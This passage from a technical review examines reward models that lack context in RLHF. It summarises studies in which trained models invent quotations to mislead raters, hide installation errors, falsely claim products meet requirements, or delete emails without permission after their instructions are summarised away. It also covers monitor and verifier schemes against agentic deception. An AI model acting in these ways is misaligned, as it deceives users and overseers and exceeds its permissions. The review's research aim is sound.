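Conversations were the hardest category on average, and Opus 4.5 scored 68.25 percent on them. The closest match to the tenant's case is a pair in which both answers are right but one set of notes has skipped some messages. The skipped messages didn't affect this question, but they could matter for the next one. With notes from a system called Mem0, Opus 4.5 chose the complete set in 45.91 percent of 159 such pairs, which is no better than guessing. With notes from A-Mem, which attaches a short topic label to each entry, it chose the complete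 set in 84.28 percent. The two systems differ in other ways, but the labels also consistently helped in a separate test that compared results with and without them.

Judging whether a summary is complete is therefore a different skill from judging whether the answer based on it is correct. A developer who checks only the answers would miss many summaries that have lost something important.

### Clipping or distraction

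Clipping a long conversation or document can remove the fact a reward model needs to judge the reply. Keeping the full text preserves that fact but can make it harder for the model to find, and it takes more compute. Existing comparisons mostly measure the drawbacks of one approach or the other, not both together.

Experiments on missing context, such as Mohammadi's with the agent's log, remove text the judge needs, while experiments on distraction keep that text and add more around it. The profile test by Ghate and colleagues is the clearest example of distraction with preferences. Fact-checking is a related task because it also involves testing a statement against a text. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy was typically lower with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens than with 2,000, even though the evidence was always present.

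Irrelevant text hurts accuracy more on some tasks than on others. In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy on questions that require combining several facts fell from 57.5 to 30.5 percent as the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On questions with the answer in a single passage, it fell only from 63.5 to 57.0 percent. The mirror question also requires combining facts, because a judge has to connect the ban on drilling with a request that doesn't mention it.

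*General Decision Models* (2026) reports that Jev and two large language models were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the context. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about longer documents, and all but one did worse with 128,000 tokens than with 32,000. These last three studies tested models on answering questions. A judge also sees the candidate replies, which may help it find the relevant passage or distract it from that passage.

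Reading a whole text costs more as it gets longer, and training a policy can require hundreds of thousands of judgements. A model can instead use software tools to search the text. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), this raised GPT-5.6's accuracy on one existing test with 128,000 tokens from 64 percent to between 70 and 86 percent, depending on the tools. On the benchmark's own four tasks, every set of tools helped in some cases and hurt in others. One set cost about $0.82 per question on those tasks. At that price, 100,000 judgements would cost about $82,000.

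None of the benchmarks for judges described here presents the same pairs once with the whole conversation and once with a clipped version. A rough calculation can still show what the choice depends on. Let s be a judge's accuracy on short inputs that contain the decisive fact, l its accuracy on the full conversation, and w its accuracy when clipping has removed that fact. If clipping removes it in a share d of conversations, the accuracy after clipping is (1 − d)s + dw. Clipping then gives better verdicts only if

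d < (s − l) / (s − w)

Suppose that w is 20 percent, because the clipped text usually makes the wrong reply look better, and that Subramanian's results at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens stand in for s and l. Kev-4B scored 78.0 and 56.1 percent at those lengths, so clipping would be better if it removed the decisive fact in fewer than about 38 percent of conversations. GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 83.1 and 80.5 percent, which lowers the limit to about 4 percent. Both limits are very uncertain because there were only 41 to 59 pairs at each length, and the pairs at different lengths aren't equally difficult. A developer could measure all four quantities by labelling a few hundred long conversations based on their full text and running the judge on the full and clipped versions.

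## What does a model learn from a reward model that lacks the context?

If a score can't depend on a fact, training on that score can't reward a policy for taking the fact into account. Suppose the policy reads the tenant's whole conversation, and so has the information to rule out drilling, but the reward model reads only the request about the mirror. The drilling instructions get the higher score whether or not a lease forbids drilling, so training makes them more likely for everyone who asks about a heavy mirror.

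Developers usually limit how far the policy can move by subtracting a penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. Let x again be the context that the reward model receives and z the missing part. If π₀(y | x, z) is the probability that the starting policy writes reply y, and τ is the strength of the penalty, the policy with the highest reward after the penalty is

π(y | x, z) ∝ π₀(y | x, z) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

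The lease is part of z, which affects the starting policy but not the score. Training therefore multiplies the odds of drilling over leaning by the same factor for tenants and homeowners.

Suppose the starting policy suggests leaning the mirror 90 percent of the time for tenants whose lease forbids drilling and 20 percent of the time for homeowners, who have no lease. If the reward model scores drilling 2 points higher than leaning and τ = 1, the odds of leaning fall by a factor of e², about 7.4. For tenants, the odds drop from 9 to 1.2, so the policy suggests leaning 55 percent of the time. For homeowners, the share falls from 20 to about 3 percent. With a reward gap of 4, the tenants' share would fall to 14 percent.

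The trained policy still gives tenants and homeowners different advice, so a developer who tested whether it notices the lease might be satisfied. But the difference is left over from the starting policy, and a weaker penalty would leave less of it. Average reward rises during training, and if most people who ask about mirrors own their homes, average usefulness may rise too.

Because the reward model can't check what a reply claims about the missing text, training can also teach the policy to make such claims up. For example, the policy may learn to answer questions about a document by quoting passages that don't exist.

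### Training on arguments about a story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of behaviour in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, and kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question. The policy, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, had to choose an answer and argue for it.

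The researchers trained separate policies with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and the other on general chatbot preferences from Chatbot Arena. In a third experiment, on programming problems, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. It counted as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

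People then judged the outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows the change in how often people approved an output, in percentage points, and two error rates, in percent. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

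| Reward used in training | Change in approval | All judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| QuALITY, general model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The outputs were barely more likely to be correct after training, but people accepted many more of the wrong ones. With the two QuALITY reward models, 71 and 76 percent of raters made more errors on the trained policy's arguments, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible raters. Raters also used the full three minutes on arguments from both before and after training, so they weren't simply working less carefully.

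One question asked what would happen if funders redirected money to open-access journals. The trained policy chose the wrong answer and supported it with an invented quotation that gave figures for the benefit to the British and US economies. The rater agreed and cited the statistics as their reason. The untrained policy also made up evidence, but raters sometimes found it irrelevant or nonsensical.

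Wen and colleagues concluded that an ordinary RLHF pipeline can teach a model to mislead people even if nobody intends it. They stressed that earlier studies had provoked this behaviour deliberately, for example by prompting a model to deceive or by designing rewards to be exploited.

### The reward model never had the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found a problem in its code. Both QuALITY reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. They could judge whether an argument sounded convincing but couldn't check it against the story. The task-specific model had also been trained without the stories.

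The policy also lacked the full context, because the code cut each story after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer. Its response was no in about 86 to 88 percent of cases.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the original code, the policies ended up choosing one letter about 98 percent of the time. The original project's starting policy already chose B in 88.5 percent of cases. Always choosing the same letter is right about half the time. A reward model without the story has little basis for penalizing this, so the policy can gain far more reward by improving its arguments than by improving its choices.

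Chandna and colleagues are nearly right to complain that the original paper doesn't mention the missing stories. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy did receive part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for an abbreviation.

### Putting the story back

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens, so they had to switch to Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer rather than after. In another run, they kept Llama 3.1 8B and the new prompts but took the story away from the reward model again and shortened it for the policy.

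| Run | Model and prompts | Story for reward model | Story for policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | Llama 2, original prompts | None | Start only | about 52% → 50% |
| Story restored | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Full | Full | 49% → 72% |
| Story removed again | Llama 3.1, new prompts | None | Start only | Stayed near 50% |

For the run with full stories, the training curves in their appendix show a different rise, from 36 to 70 percent. Guessing between two possible answers would score 50 percent, so the 36 percent figure probably counts unfinished outputs as wrong. The researchers report that some early outputs hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Both pairs of figures show a large improvement.

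The last two rows of the table are the most useful comparison because they use the same model and prompts. The policy learned to answer correctly when the reward model had the story, but learned almost nothing about which answer was right when the story was missing. The missing context therefore explains the failure to learn.

Missing context doesn't explain the reward hacking as clearly. Chandna and colleagues, who define reward hacking here as rising reward with falling accuracy, attribute it in the original set-up entirely to the missing context. Their own results don't support this. When they removed the context again with a newer model and new prompts, the reward hacking did not return, so missing context was not enough to cause it in that set-up. Missing context may still have been necessary with the old model and prompts, but nobody has tested Llama 2 with adequate context, and the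 researchers didn't test the new model and the new prompts separately.

Falling accuracy is also a poor sign of hacking for a policy that starts near 50 percent. Even in the original set-up, accuracy fell by only about 2 points. A policy could keep guessing and write more persuasive arguments for its guesses without any change in accuracy. The most worrying result in the original study was that people accepted more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human raters, so their run without the story can't rule out that the policy became more persuasive.

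The policy's context and the reward model's context also changed together. In the tenant's case, the policy has the whole conversation and only the reward model lacks part of it. An experiment matching that case would withhold context only from the reward model. The policy could then answer correctly but would get little reward for doing so.

In the original study, Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than before. The study doesn't specify whether these policies had the same shortened stories. If they did, they could still learn something useful from them once the reward depended on the truth. The result suggests that the reward model's lack of context caused some of the harm by itself.

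### How realistic was the set-up?

The original researchers replied that they had left the story out of the reward model's input on purpose, to imitate people who judge a long article in limited time and can't check every claim. They also pointed out that they had never explicitly rewarded deception, and that popular training libraries commonly cut long text. They argued that large AI companies might be able to afford long inputs, but many smaller ones can't.

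Chandna and colleagues answer that a company would treat these cuts as serious bugs. The human judges in the earlier research that inspired the set-up also lacked the full story, but they had help such as opposing arguments and a tool that marked genuine quotations. A judge without such help can't tell a fabricated quotation from a real one.

The comparison with hurried human raters is only partly convincing. At an ordinary reading speed, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes, so raters with three minutes had to judge from part of the text. But the reward model was a much weaker judge than the raters it stood for, because they could search for a quotation or look up a name, and it had nothing to search.

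A training run can still be realistic if it doesn't follow good practice. Library defaults can cut text without warning, and readers and reviewers who had the code and the paper didn't notice these cuts. The experiment is better evidence about what a faulty pipeline can do than about RLHF in general. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and they add that this has already happened in production systems that learned from users' ratings.

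Their criticism is also weaker for the programming task, because they didn't rerun that experiment and the code truncated only about 30 to 35 percent of the problem descriptions. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the reward lacked the results of all but two tests. After training, incorrect programs often passed every test that the human raters wrote. One of them passed only 26.8 percent of the full test set, while the untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the rater's first test.

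### When hiding a failure earns more reward

A mathematical model can separate the effect of missing information from the quirks of particular models and prompts, which the QuALITY experiments can't do. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) use such a model in *When Your AIs Deceive You* to analyse a human evaluator who sees only part of what an AI agent did.

In their simplest example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that depends on them. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with a setting that suppresses error messages. A hidden failure is worse for the user than a visible one, so suppose it subtracts 6.

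A log that mentions only the drivers could now mean either that the agent stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1 in total, or that it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth −5. An evaluator who considers the two equally likely will value the log at −2, while a log with a visible failure is worth −4. The hidden failure therefore looks 2 points better than the visible one, although it is 1 point worse.

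The table compares three strategies under two sets of assumptions. The true value is the average over successes and failures, and the apparent value is what the evaluator would estimate from the logs. Ordinary RLHF selects the strategy with the highest apparent value.

| Strategy | True value, CUDA succeeds 50% of the time, mild suspicion | Apparent value | True value, CUDA succeeds 10% of the time, strong suspicion | Apparent value |
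|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

A mildly suspicious evaluator sees a 50 percent chance that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure. The agent should try CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF teaches it to hide them unless the evaluator puts that chance above 5/6, or about 83 percent.

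A strongly suspicious evaluator puts that chance at 90 percent. CUDA is also unlikely to install, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But stopping produces the log that the evaluator distrusts. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, and to leave the errors visible to prove that it isn't hiding anything.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

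Lang and colleagues give these two failures precise definitions. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and let G_obs(s) be the value that the evaluator expects after seeing only the observable part. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Write J(π) for a policy's average true value, J_obs(π) for its average apparent value, and Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for its average errors.

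- A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with another policy, if both Ē⁺ and J_obs are higher. It looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification, compared with another policy, if both Ē⁻ and J are lower. The evaluator underestimates it less, but it does worse.

In the CUDA example with mild suspicion, hiding errors raises the average overestimation from 0 to 1.5. With strong suspicion, trying CUDA openly reduces the underestimation from 5.4 to 0, but also lowers true value by 3.5 points. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive.

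The main theorem applies when each event always produces the same observation. Suppose RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly the best, and a truly best policy doesn't get the highest apparent value. The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best one. The proof is short. For any policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so the selected policy must have a higher Ē⁺ or a lower Ē⁻ than the best policy. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

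The argument applies equally well when the evaluator is a reward model with clipped context instead of a person, as long as its score, G_obs, is on the same scale as the true value. We can therefore use it to classify the possible failures, but not to predict how often they will occur or how large they will be.

When a chatbot invents a quotation in an argument about a missing story, that is a form of deceptive inflation. A chatbot might also overjustify, by repeating half the conversation to show that it took the context into account. In a similar case from Lang and colleagues, succeeding silently looks the same as doing nothing, so an agent produces a long log that the user would rather not read.

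The gap between apparent and true value disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. An evaluator who knew that an agent always hides errors would give no credit for a clean log. A reward model usually can't adjust this way, because developers train it on replies from earlier policies and then keep it fixed. If "I checked your booking" was nearly always true in the training data, the reward model can keep favouring the phrase long after the policy starts using it without checking.

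### When feedback still reveals the true values

A learning system can sometimes correct for the evaluator's missing context if it knows what the evaluator believed. Lang and colleagues imagine a system that has unlimited feedback and knows how likely the evaluator thinks each explanation is for every log. The system can then search for true values that would have produced the feedback.

In one of their examples, the agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and may then install NumPy, a Python library, for another 5. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. Suppose the evaluator sees a 10 percent chance that NumPy is there and values such a log at 1.5. The learning system can work out from other logs that Python alone is worth 1. If v is the value of Python with NumPy, then

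0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × v = 1.5

and v must be 6, which is correct.

The same method fails for CUDA. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and the evaluator can't infer the value of either kind of success from any other log. If the evaluator considers both kinds equally likely and values the log at 11, both could be worth 11, or one could be worth 111 and the other −89. A system that assigned 111 to a success with suppressed errors would teach the agent to suppress them every time.

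The general condition uses two sets of possible changes to the true values. The first contains every change that leaves the evaluator's expected value the same for all observations. In the notation of Lang and colleagues this is ker B, where B is the table of the evaluator's beliefs. The second, im Γ, contains every change that could come from altering the rewards of individual steps. Feedback determines the true values, apart from a constant added to all of them, exactly when

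ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}

The only change in both sets is zero. When this condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary reward learning with learning that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs in four simulated versions of the two installation tasks. Ordinary reward learning never led to the best policy. Accounting for beliefs did so in three versions, though the researchers attributed one of these successes, where the feedback was ambiguous, to luck. They also knew the simulated evaluator's beliefs exactly, which would be impossible with real people.

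A follow-up replaces beliefs about whole sequences of events with something more manageable. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each sequence by features, such as whether the agent finished the task. An evaluator's rating of an observation o is then

G_obs(o) = Σ_ω ε(o, ω) R(ω)

where ε(o, ω) is how strongly the evaluator believes feature ω to be present and R(ω) is how much they value it. In an early RLHF experiment, for instance, people praised a simulated robot hand that seemed to have grasped a ball but was only in front of it. A system that knew what they believed could credit their praise to grasping the ball instead of to holding the hand in front of it.

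The evaluator's values can be recovered if their beliefs, taken over all observations, cover every combination of features that can occur. If evaluators never suspect a hidden error in any log, their ratings contain no information about how much they would mind one. Likewise, if none of the people who labelled a reward model's training data has seen a lease, even a perfect analysis of their choices can't reveal how much a broken lease matters. Lang and Forré suggest that existing AI models could help represent people's beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

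### Feedback after the outcome

The missing context can also be an outcome that hasn't happened yet. For example, a shopper might buy a television on a chatbot's advice and rate the advice before the television arrives. The rating then depends on the shopper's expectations, which the chatbot can influence. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training improves if the evaluator learns the outcome before giving a rating.

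The researchers simulated a shop in which a chatbot could read the full specifications of three products and the customer couldn't. The customer, who had a requirement such as 8K resolution, asked questions and then bought one product or none. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after learning how the purchase had turned out. They collected 10,000 comparisons of each kind for training.

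They set true utility to 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, true utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero. One chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Training on feedback given after the outcome raised both satisfaction and utility, and the resulting chatbot said that no product met the requirement.

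The researchers then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Ratings range from 1 to 5, and regret is the share of buyers who chose to return the product.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought. A developer who relied on immediate ratings, given at the end of each conversation, would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility.

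The method uses simulated outcomes because letting real people make bad purchases for training would be slow and unethical. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't need to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. The simulator works out the outcome without reading the chatbot's claims, so a false claim about 8K resolution can't change whether the television has it. An inaccurate simulator could still teach the chatbot to give bad advice, but it wouldn't reward exaggeration itself.

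The experiment suits the method well because the utility formula mostly measures whether a product meets one stated requirement, which is easy to reveal. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new, so when they later rated the chatbot, they couldn't penalise it for wrongly talking them out of a good purchase. Participants also chose from a few fixed questions and received prepared answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with long or complicated consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

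Hindsight would help the tenant only if the simulator had the missing message. With that message, the simulator might predict a complaint from the landlord. Without it, the simulator would predict a mirror hanging safely on the wall, which would make the drilling instructions look even better.

### Agents rewarded for the final result

Recent work applies the same theory to agents that use tools. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, start from agents whose reward depends mainly on the final result. (This group is separate from the one behind *MUSIC*.) They add a second model, the monitor, which reads the agent's full record and reports any deception it finds. A third model, the verifier, checks each report against the record. The agent's payoff is

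R_obs(o) − λV

where R_obs(o) is the ordinary reward for the visible result, V is the verifier's score for the monitor's report, and λ sets the size of the penalty. V is positive when the report correctly exposes deception and zero when it correctly finds none. A false or unsupported report gives a negative V, which counts against the monitor.

The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by deception. In the CUDA example with mild suspicion, hiding errors has an apparent value of 4.5 and showing them has 3.5. A hidden failure occurs half the time. If the monitor always catches it and V is then 1, hiding has a lower value than showing when 4.5 − 0.5λ < 3.5, which requires λ > 2.

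The system still works if the verifier makes some mistakes. A correct verifier gives c to a report that exposes deception, 0 to a correct report that nothing is wrong, and −c to a bad report. The best report therefore scores at least c more than a wrong one, so a wrong report can't come out ahead if the verifier's average error is less than c/2. Li and colleagues prove that, with such a verifier and a large enough penalty, every stable outcome of the game has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The proof assumes that an agent can be honest and still perform as well as possible.

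In the reported experiments with Gemma and Qwen models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method improved on the strongest alternative by 26.0 percent in reducing deception in role-playing tasks. Success without deception improved by 15.3 percent on a search task and 39.8 percent on a shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent.

These results concern small models, and another model decides what counts as verified deception. The approach also assumes the monitor can read the whole record. If the record is too long for the reward model, it may be too long for the monitor as well, and the agent would again receive no penalty for an error hidden in the part the monitor doesn't see.

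## What can be done when the full context does not fit?

The simplest fix is to use a judge with a larger input limit. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test for agents that operate computers, uses a judge that reads a run of hundreds of steps in a single request. If no available judge has a large enough limit, or using one costs too much, a developer can leave long conversations out of the data or give the judge a shorter text that still contains the fact the judgment depends on.

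### Dropping long examples

Dropping every pair that exceeds the length limit, as TRL does by default when training reward models, needs no extra computation but changes the mix of data. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 8,000 short pairs and 2,000 over the limit, and an early message decides the preference in 2 percent of the short pairs and 15 percent of the long ones. That makes 160 + 300 = 460 pairs from which the reward model can learn to use early messages. Dropping the long pairs removes 20 percent of the data but 65 percent of those 460 pairs.

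A developer can check for this by comparing the mix of tasks and lengths before and after the filter. Training on some of the long pairs at a higher limit would restore part of what the filter removed.

Most experiments on dropping examples concern replies that exceed a length limit during reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025) points out that a low reward for a cut-off reply can penalise sound reasoning for its length, and tries filtering such replies out of the loss. Later results are mixed. *Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for reasoning, found that the filter helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but mostly removed unproductive replies at higher limits. In the last training stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the model trained without the filter scored 1.2 to 2.9 points higher on four tests with a 32,000-token limit.

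Cutting a reply also does less harm than cutting a context. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that reward models trained on shortened replies can still judge complete ones. The start of a reply often shows how good the rest will be, but the remaining part of a context may give no hint of what was cut, as when a discussion of lamps is kept and an earlier mention of a lease is lost.

Dropping long conversations during reinforcement learning keeps a developer from rewarding the policy wrongly for them, but it also leaves the policy without useful rewards for them. The policy may also apply what it learned from short conversations to long ones, including a preference for drilling.

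### Checking a reply against retrieved passages

A developer can give the judge only the relevant passages of a long text instead of dropping the text entirely. *LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method of this kind for questions about long documents. A general language model, GLM-4, gives each reply four scores from 0 to 10, and their average is the reward.

1. For helpfulness, the judge reads the request and the reply without the document.
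2. For logicality, it looks for contradictions and faulty reasoning in the reply, again without the document.
3. For faithfulness, it splits the reply into factual statements. A search tool finds the five 128-token passages closest to each statement, and the judge gives the statement 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. With n statements and scores aᵢ, the result is 10 × Σaᵢ / n.
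4. For completeness, it reads the document in chunks of 4,096 tokens, extracts what is relevant to the request, and rates the reply against the combined extracts.

A document of 32,768 tokens and a reply with 12 statements would take about 24 calls to the judge: 12 for the statements, 8 for the chunks and 4 for the other steps. The completeness step still reads the whole document, so the method shortens each input more than it reduces the total input. But the extracts depend only on the request, so a developer could reuse them for every reply to that request.

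Zhang and colleagues compared several methods with human preferences on 464 pairs of replies.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Reward model without the document | 58.3% |
| GLM-4 comparing both replies, with the whole document | 57.1% |
| LongReward | 66.2% |
| LongReward without the faithfulness score | 57.8% |
| LongReward without the completeness score | 57.8% |

GLM-4 did no better with the whole document than a reward model did without it, and LongReward lost its advantage when either of the scores that use the document was left out. The 464 pairs of replies answer only 50 different questions, so the figures are less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Judges have also improved since 2024, as GPT-5.6's results on Long-RewardBench show, so giving a judge the whole document may now work better than it did then.

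Training gave a similar but less clear result. GLM-4-9B's average on long-text tests rose from 56.6 to 62.1 when LongReward chose the preference pairs. It rose to 59.9 when the reward model that never received the document chose them, so more than half of the gain didn't require a judge that had the document. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 55.0 to 59.9 with LongReward and to 56.2 with the other reward model.

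LongReward might fail in the tenant's case. The helpfulness step would favour drilling because it leaves out the conversation. The faithfulness step checks whether the reply's statements have support, but "drill a pilot hole" is an instruction, not a claim about what the tenant wrote. Only the completeness step could catch the problem, if the judge recognised that a message about a lease is relevant to a question about a mirror. Zhang and colleagues leave long-running dialogues to future work.

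### Rewards for finding the evidence

Tang and colleagues use selected passages to create training data for a judge. Other successors reward the policy itself for finding the right evidence. In *LongRLVR* (2026), the policy lists the passages it will use before it answers. Its context reward is

η F + (1 − η) r F

where r is the reward for the answer, η is a weight between 0 and 1, and F combines the share of listed passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that are listed. This discourages the policy from listing everything. If 4 of 40 passages matter and F weights the two shares equally, listing all 40 gives an F of only 0.18.

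*LongR* (2026) scores a quotation by how much more predictable it becomes when a model has the document. An exact date from the document scores well, but a general remark that any model could have written scores near zero. When the researchers used the raw gain in predictability, the policy learned to produce long or obscure passages, so they switched to a relative measure.

*LongRLVR* needs training examples in which the relevant passages are identified, and ordinary preference data doesn't identify them. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) also discards questions that can mostly be answered from a single passage. That encourages the policy to combine evidence, but it would exclude cases like the tenant's, where the answer depends on one message.

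### What summaries lose and add

Summaries are already common in agent systems. When an agent's history nears the input limit, the software replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's lasting instructions survive this step. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but after it, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction.

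They then inserted 15 such instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the compaction methods kept 17 percent of the instructions. Language models writing the summaries usually kept more of the instructions near the end than of those at the start, where a tenant might mention a lease.

Summaries of real coding sessions kept far more. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 user requirements from 44 sessions and found 81 percent of them in the next summary. Better summarizing models and different test histories may each explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues built each chat history from about 128 separate conversations, so an instruction from the first could reasonably look out of date by the end. But even in coding histories with naturally occurring instructions, no method they tested kept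 more than 28.6 percent.

Summaries lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. In the real sessions, they omitted 6.2 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what not to do or touch. A ban on drilling belongs in the last group. Repeated summarizing makes the loss worse. On a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Salle and colleagues found that test scores often hardly changed, because the agent could recover its progress from saved files.

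Summaries can also list tasks that nobody requested. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, found no source for up to 67.7 percent of the unfinished tasks that one summarizer listed. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent's mistake followed a specific summary entry. A judge that relies on such a summary might mark a reply down for not doing something the user never asked for.

Their remedy deletes entries that have no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. This raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percent. For a chat, the filter would also have to accept the user's messages as sources. Otherwise, it could delete the entry about the lease.

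Wang and colleagues instead keep a separate list of instructions. A small model reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to the list, which the software attaches to the summary. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of the instructions. On questions with two possible answers, the model receiving the summary followed the instruction 93 to 96 percent of the time with the list and about 54 percent without it. "My lease forbids drilling" is a fact rather than an instruction to the chatbot, so the small model would need to collect such facts as well.

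### Summarizing after the replies exist

Checking a summary against its source catches false statements more easily than omissions, because a missing fact contradicts nothing. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute roughly 90 percent of the summary failures in their tests to omissions. Their system lets the agent continue from the full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent needed for its next few steps. The system raised task accuracy by up to 8.8 points.

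A reward model's summarizer has the advantage of running after the request and both replies exist, so it can look for whatever would help to choose between them. A summary written after the mirror question could include the lease even if an earlier summary had left it out. The summarizer should copy the relevant messages without ranking the replies, because the reward model may otherwise just follow that ranking. This approach still requires a model with a long input limit to read the full history once per request.

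*ACON* (2025) suggests a way to improve the summarizer's instructions. It compares tasks that an agent completes with the full history but fails with a compressed one, then has a language model revise the instructions. A developer could do the same with verdicts that change when a summary replaces the history.

Few studies have tested whether judges reach the same verdict on two replies when they see a summary instead of the full conversation. Siro and colleagues tested this kind of change with human raters in their study of film recommendations. One of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested works from a summary of changes between web pages, but its rating scale and prompt also differ from those of the other judges.

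The closest comparison comes from *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025). Models judged how relevant a document was to a search query, using either the whole document or a summary of about 80 or 120 tokens. When GPT-4o labelled documents as either relevant or not, using summaries changed its agreement with human labels by less than 0.01 in kappa.

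Llama 3.1 8B was less stable. On one set of queries, it labelled 54 percent of the full documents irrelevant, compared with 30 percent of the shorter summaries and 63 percent of the longer summaries. The results for GPT-4o are encouraging, but they may not carry over to comparing replies. A summary usually preserves a document's topic, while a preference between replies may depend on one detail. Two of the three collections also consist of short passages, and the published agreement figures don't show how many individual verdicts changed.

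### Rubrics written from the full context

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging replies to one request. A strong model can read the whole conversation once and write the rubric, and a cheaper judge can then apply it to every reply. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) classes each criterion as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall. For the tenant, an essential criterion would be "Makes no holes in the wall, because the lease forbids drilling".

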